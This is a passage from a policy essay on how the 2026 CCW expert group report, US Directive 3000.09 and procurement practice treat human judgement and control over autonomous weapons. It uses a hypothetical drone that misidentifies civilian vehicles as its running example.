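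The chair had also changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". In the new order, "human" describes only the judgement. Pakistan feared that people might take this to mean a machine could control itself. Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase suggested continuing human control over the weapon's operation.

Britain gave the most helpful defence of the new order. Its delegate said that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army may need, since some measures apply to the weapon itself and others to how and where people use it. People make the legally required judgements about expected harm and military advantage, and the control measures put them into effect.

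On Britain's account, the programmer's boundary rule would be a measure of control in the valley, but someone who knew about the valley would have to judge what the drone might do inside the boundary. The account therefore gives engineers a proper share in control without claiming that they judged the attack. Its weakness is that an army could install excellent controls even if the judgement behind them was careless or nobody had made one.

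The report seems to have kept the new word order. On the day the group adopted it, Türkiye referred to the mentions of "control and human judgment" throughout the text, according to a United Nations transcript. Türkiye stated for the record that these references create no standard beyond existing law and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Norway, Pakistan and the ICRC had already accepted that control need not be constant and direct, but they disagreed with other delegations about what people must still be able to do when it isn't.

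Türkiye also said that the rule against a weapon changing its own mission parameters doesn't prohibit autonomous functions within parameters that a person has already authorised. Those functions would include the drone's search for armoured vehicles. This is Türkiye's interpretation, and other governments haven't agreed to it by adopting the same report.

### What the final report left out

The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report's working description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a weapon "is capable of". The chair recorded that the purpose a weapon was designed for and its primary function don't matter, and that the group had considered proposals to include them but had not adopted them. A manufacturer therefore can't take a drone out of the category by selling it as a surveillance aircraft if it can also find and attack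 targets by itself.

According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the final report omits the December draft's references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch blames a few governments, including those of Russia and the United States, for demanding changes to wording that had wide support.

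The paragraph on design, development and use stayed in the draft until almost the end of the negotiations. The chair moved it to the end of the text to make clear that it applied to everything before it, a change welcomed by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. Russia wanted to delete the paragraph because, according to another United Nations transcript, its delegate considered it superfluous when the paragraph on legal reviews already covered the stages of development. On 3 September, the day before adoption, the chair was still proposing a clarified version.

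Russia's argument is weak because a legal review serves a different purpose. Reviewers might approve the drone for use in open desert without asking why its commander can't limit the number of engagements. A duty to consider such limits during design would make the programmer address that question while a setting was still easy to add. Even so, the deletion matters less than it seems, because the deleted paragraph only required people to take the rules into account.

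The report still addresses the design stage to some extent. The chair presented it to the treaty's members the following week and said, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that it still contains measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life. Türkiye's statement confirms that legal reviews remain. But the separate request for judgement and control across the lifecycle seems to have been dropped before the final week, since the numbered paragraphs under discussion by then went straight from legal reviews to testing.

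The loss of the term "predictability" and the three related terms may matter more to engineers. Pakistan had called these qualities the conditions for human judgement. A commander can determine that an attack will be lawful only if he can predict what the weapon will do, and he can rely on that prediction only if the weapon behaves consistently. Investigators later need to trace and explain what happened. Russia objected that nobody had agreed on what the terms meant or how to apply them.

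Russia's objection to "explainability" was reasonable, because the term could mean anything from a list of the conditions a vehicle met to a full account of a classifier's inner workings. Its objection to "reliability" is much less convincing, because testers routinely measure it. The group could have kept "reliability", or defined the other terms, as Russia offered to do.

Instead, the chair described a requirement that people "can" understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects. According to a United Nations transcript, he had explained on 3 September that it is difficult to ensure that someone actually understands. He is right about the difficulty, but the change lets an army satisfy the rule with a clear manual that its commander hasn't read. The army would also satisfy it if the commander mistook a score of 0.9 for a 90% chance that an object was a tank, as long as he could have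 learned that this was wrong.

The chair also dropped a paragraph under which states would have refrained from manufacturing, acquiring or transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully. He thought the subject might return in later negotiations. Without that paragraph, the text still restricts the use of such weapons, but less of it applies to the companies that make and export them. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, though both still regarded the revised draft as a basis for agreement.

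Türkiye added a reservation that makes claims about design harder to check. Its delegate said nothing in the report requires states to share proprietary technology, source code or training datasets. Governments have understandable reasons for secrecy, since an enemy who knew the drone's training data could disguise tanks more effectively. But if a state claims it controls a weapon through its design, most of the evidence is in the code, the data and the test results. Other states would have to take the claim on trust, whereas they can sometimes observe where an army uses a weapon and for how long.

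### The Review Conference

The treaty's members had to decide in November what to do with the report. By the middle of their Review Conference in Geneva, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. JURIST, a legal news service, reports that major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

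On 21 November 2026, the conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the compromise a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules.

No CCW protocol currently specifies how much human control governments must build into an autonomous weapon. Existing law still applies, but governments disagree about what it requires. Russia said in September that human control is important but that states should choose its specific forms and methods. A government that took this view could name its design standards as its form of control. Other governments could object but, under the consensus rule, could not overrule it.

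### The American directive

Directive 3000.09, the United States' national policy on the design of autonomous weapons, requires designers to build them so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for rigorous testing under realistic conditions and for controls that trained operators can readily understand. Sari was still citing the version of 25 January 2023 in 2026.

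Under the directive, design matters but does not replace the user's judgement. Engineers must make it possible for commanders and operators to exercise judgement, and those who use the weapon must do so with appropriate care. The drone's programmer might have done her part by providing clear settings, honest test results and a reliable limit on the search area. Whether the commander then exercised enough judgement would depend on how he used them.

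The directive doesn't set a minimum for what counts as "appropriate", so officials could disagree about the drone. One who wanted to approve it could say that choosing the valley and the two hours was an appropriate level of judgement for a weapon meant to work through jamming. A more cautious official could reply that it was far too little in a valley with farms.

American diplomats have defended this flexibility abroad. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* explains that several delegations wanted to require context-appropriate or meaningful human control at every stage of a weapon's life, but the United States has consistently opposed such fixed formulas. According to Pakistan's delegate, the United States proposed in the September debate that people give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before the weapon's use. Those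 measures could include design choices, but the choices would still be a means of carrying out someone's judgement.

Political support for limits seems to be weakening. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, notes that the US pledged in its 2025 National Security Strategy to dominate autonomous weapons. In January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a memo on adopting military AI faster. Neither the strategy nor the memo changes what the directive requires of designers, but a team told to hurry will have less time for the realistic tests that a commander's judgement depends on.

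### "Responsible by design"

In its *Strategic Guidance Report* (September 2025), the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) proposes that military AI be "responsible by design", which means dealing with responsibility from the start of a project instead of adding safeguards to a finished system. Jeroen van den Hoven, who helped develop the tracing condition, was one of the commissioners.

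According to CIGI's summary of the report, military AI systems must comply with international law, and human responsibility must be built into every stage of their lives, from design and testing to oversight in use. The commission also wanted to bar AI from ever authorising a nuclear strike, and recommended a permanent international dialogue and a network of specialists. Under the proposal, designers would take on more responsibility, but everyone involved after the design stage would still have some.

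"Lawful by design" would be a much stronger promise, that a supplier had built a weapon so well that using it would be lawful. Bruun and Goussac explain that a government shouldn't accept this promise because design can't guarantee lawful use, even though a supplier's choices affect an army's ability to comply with the law, and because the legal duty stays with the state. They also observe that few suppliers advertise legal expertise. This is weak evidence about what the companies know, since a manufacturer may employ good lawyers without advertising them, but it gives a buyer reason to ask about legal expertise.

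The earlier example of two districts supports them. With the same software and threshold, most of the vehicles the drones flagged were military in one district and civilian in the other, so no supplier could truthfully certify the drone as lawful for both. A supplier could instead promise that the drone will stay inside the boundary it is given, or that it met a stated error rate in stated tests. Those promises are narrower but much more useful, because a commander can compare the test conditions with the place he intends to use the drone.

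Bode (2026), a researcher who advised the commission, likewise told a UN meeting that people and AI systems influence each other, especially during deployment and use. Suppliers affect that relationship even when they are absent, because they design what the operator sees. If the drone's screen showed only a green box around each supposed tank, an operator with a working radio would have the authority to stop an attack but very little reason to do so.

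### What an army can ask of its supplier

Procurement is a government's best opportunity to turn these principles into requirements that suppliers must meet. In March 2026, Goussac spoke at a SIPRI briefing for diplomats on a report about procurement. The event description, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026), identifies procurement as the phase in which armies carry out legal reviews, specify how people and machines will interact, and seek assurance that the system works as promised.

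The army's contract needed to ask for particular things, such as the labelling guide, a list of the vehicle types in the training pictures, and separate test results for each type. Merely requiring the drone to be "responsible by design" would not have helped the excavator's driver. An officer who read in the guide that any vehicle with tracks counted as armoured might well have thought of excavators. If he hadn't, he would probably have noticed test results showing that the drone flagged nearly all of them.

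Armies may also need help thinking of such cases. To support governments' legal analysis, UNIDIR has developed a field manual with realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, along with questions about how humanitarian law applies to each. A buyer could also give the scenarios to a supplier and ask what the weapon would do in each one. The buyer would quickly learn whether anyone had considered rescuers working in rubble.

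Suppliers may withhold some of this information to keep it from competitors. The December draft acknowledged "commercial restrictions on proprietary information" when it encouraged states to exchange experience of legal reviews. An army buying a weapon has more leverage than a foreign government because it can decline to buy, but it loses much of that leverage once it depends on one company for updates and retraining.

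A continuing contract can give a supplier more influence than the programmer of a finished drone has. Suppose the manufacturer receives flight records every evening, retrains the classifier overnight and can switch off any drone remotely. It would then know something about where the army was using its drones, and it could prevent further attacks if earlier ones had gone wrong. That would be much closer to control over the campaign. But the company would also be helping to run a war, and a government could hardly keep saying that the company's engineers finished their work before the fighting began.

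None of these arrangements helps much if the buyer doesn't want to be careful. The army itself asked for the lower threshold, after the manufacturer had delivered a drone that would not have attacked the excavator. A good contract would have required the company to explain which additional vehicles the drone would attack, but somebody in the army with the authority to refuse the change would still have had to read the explanation.
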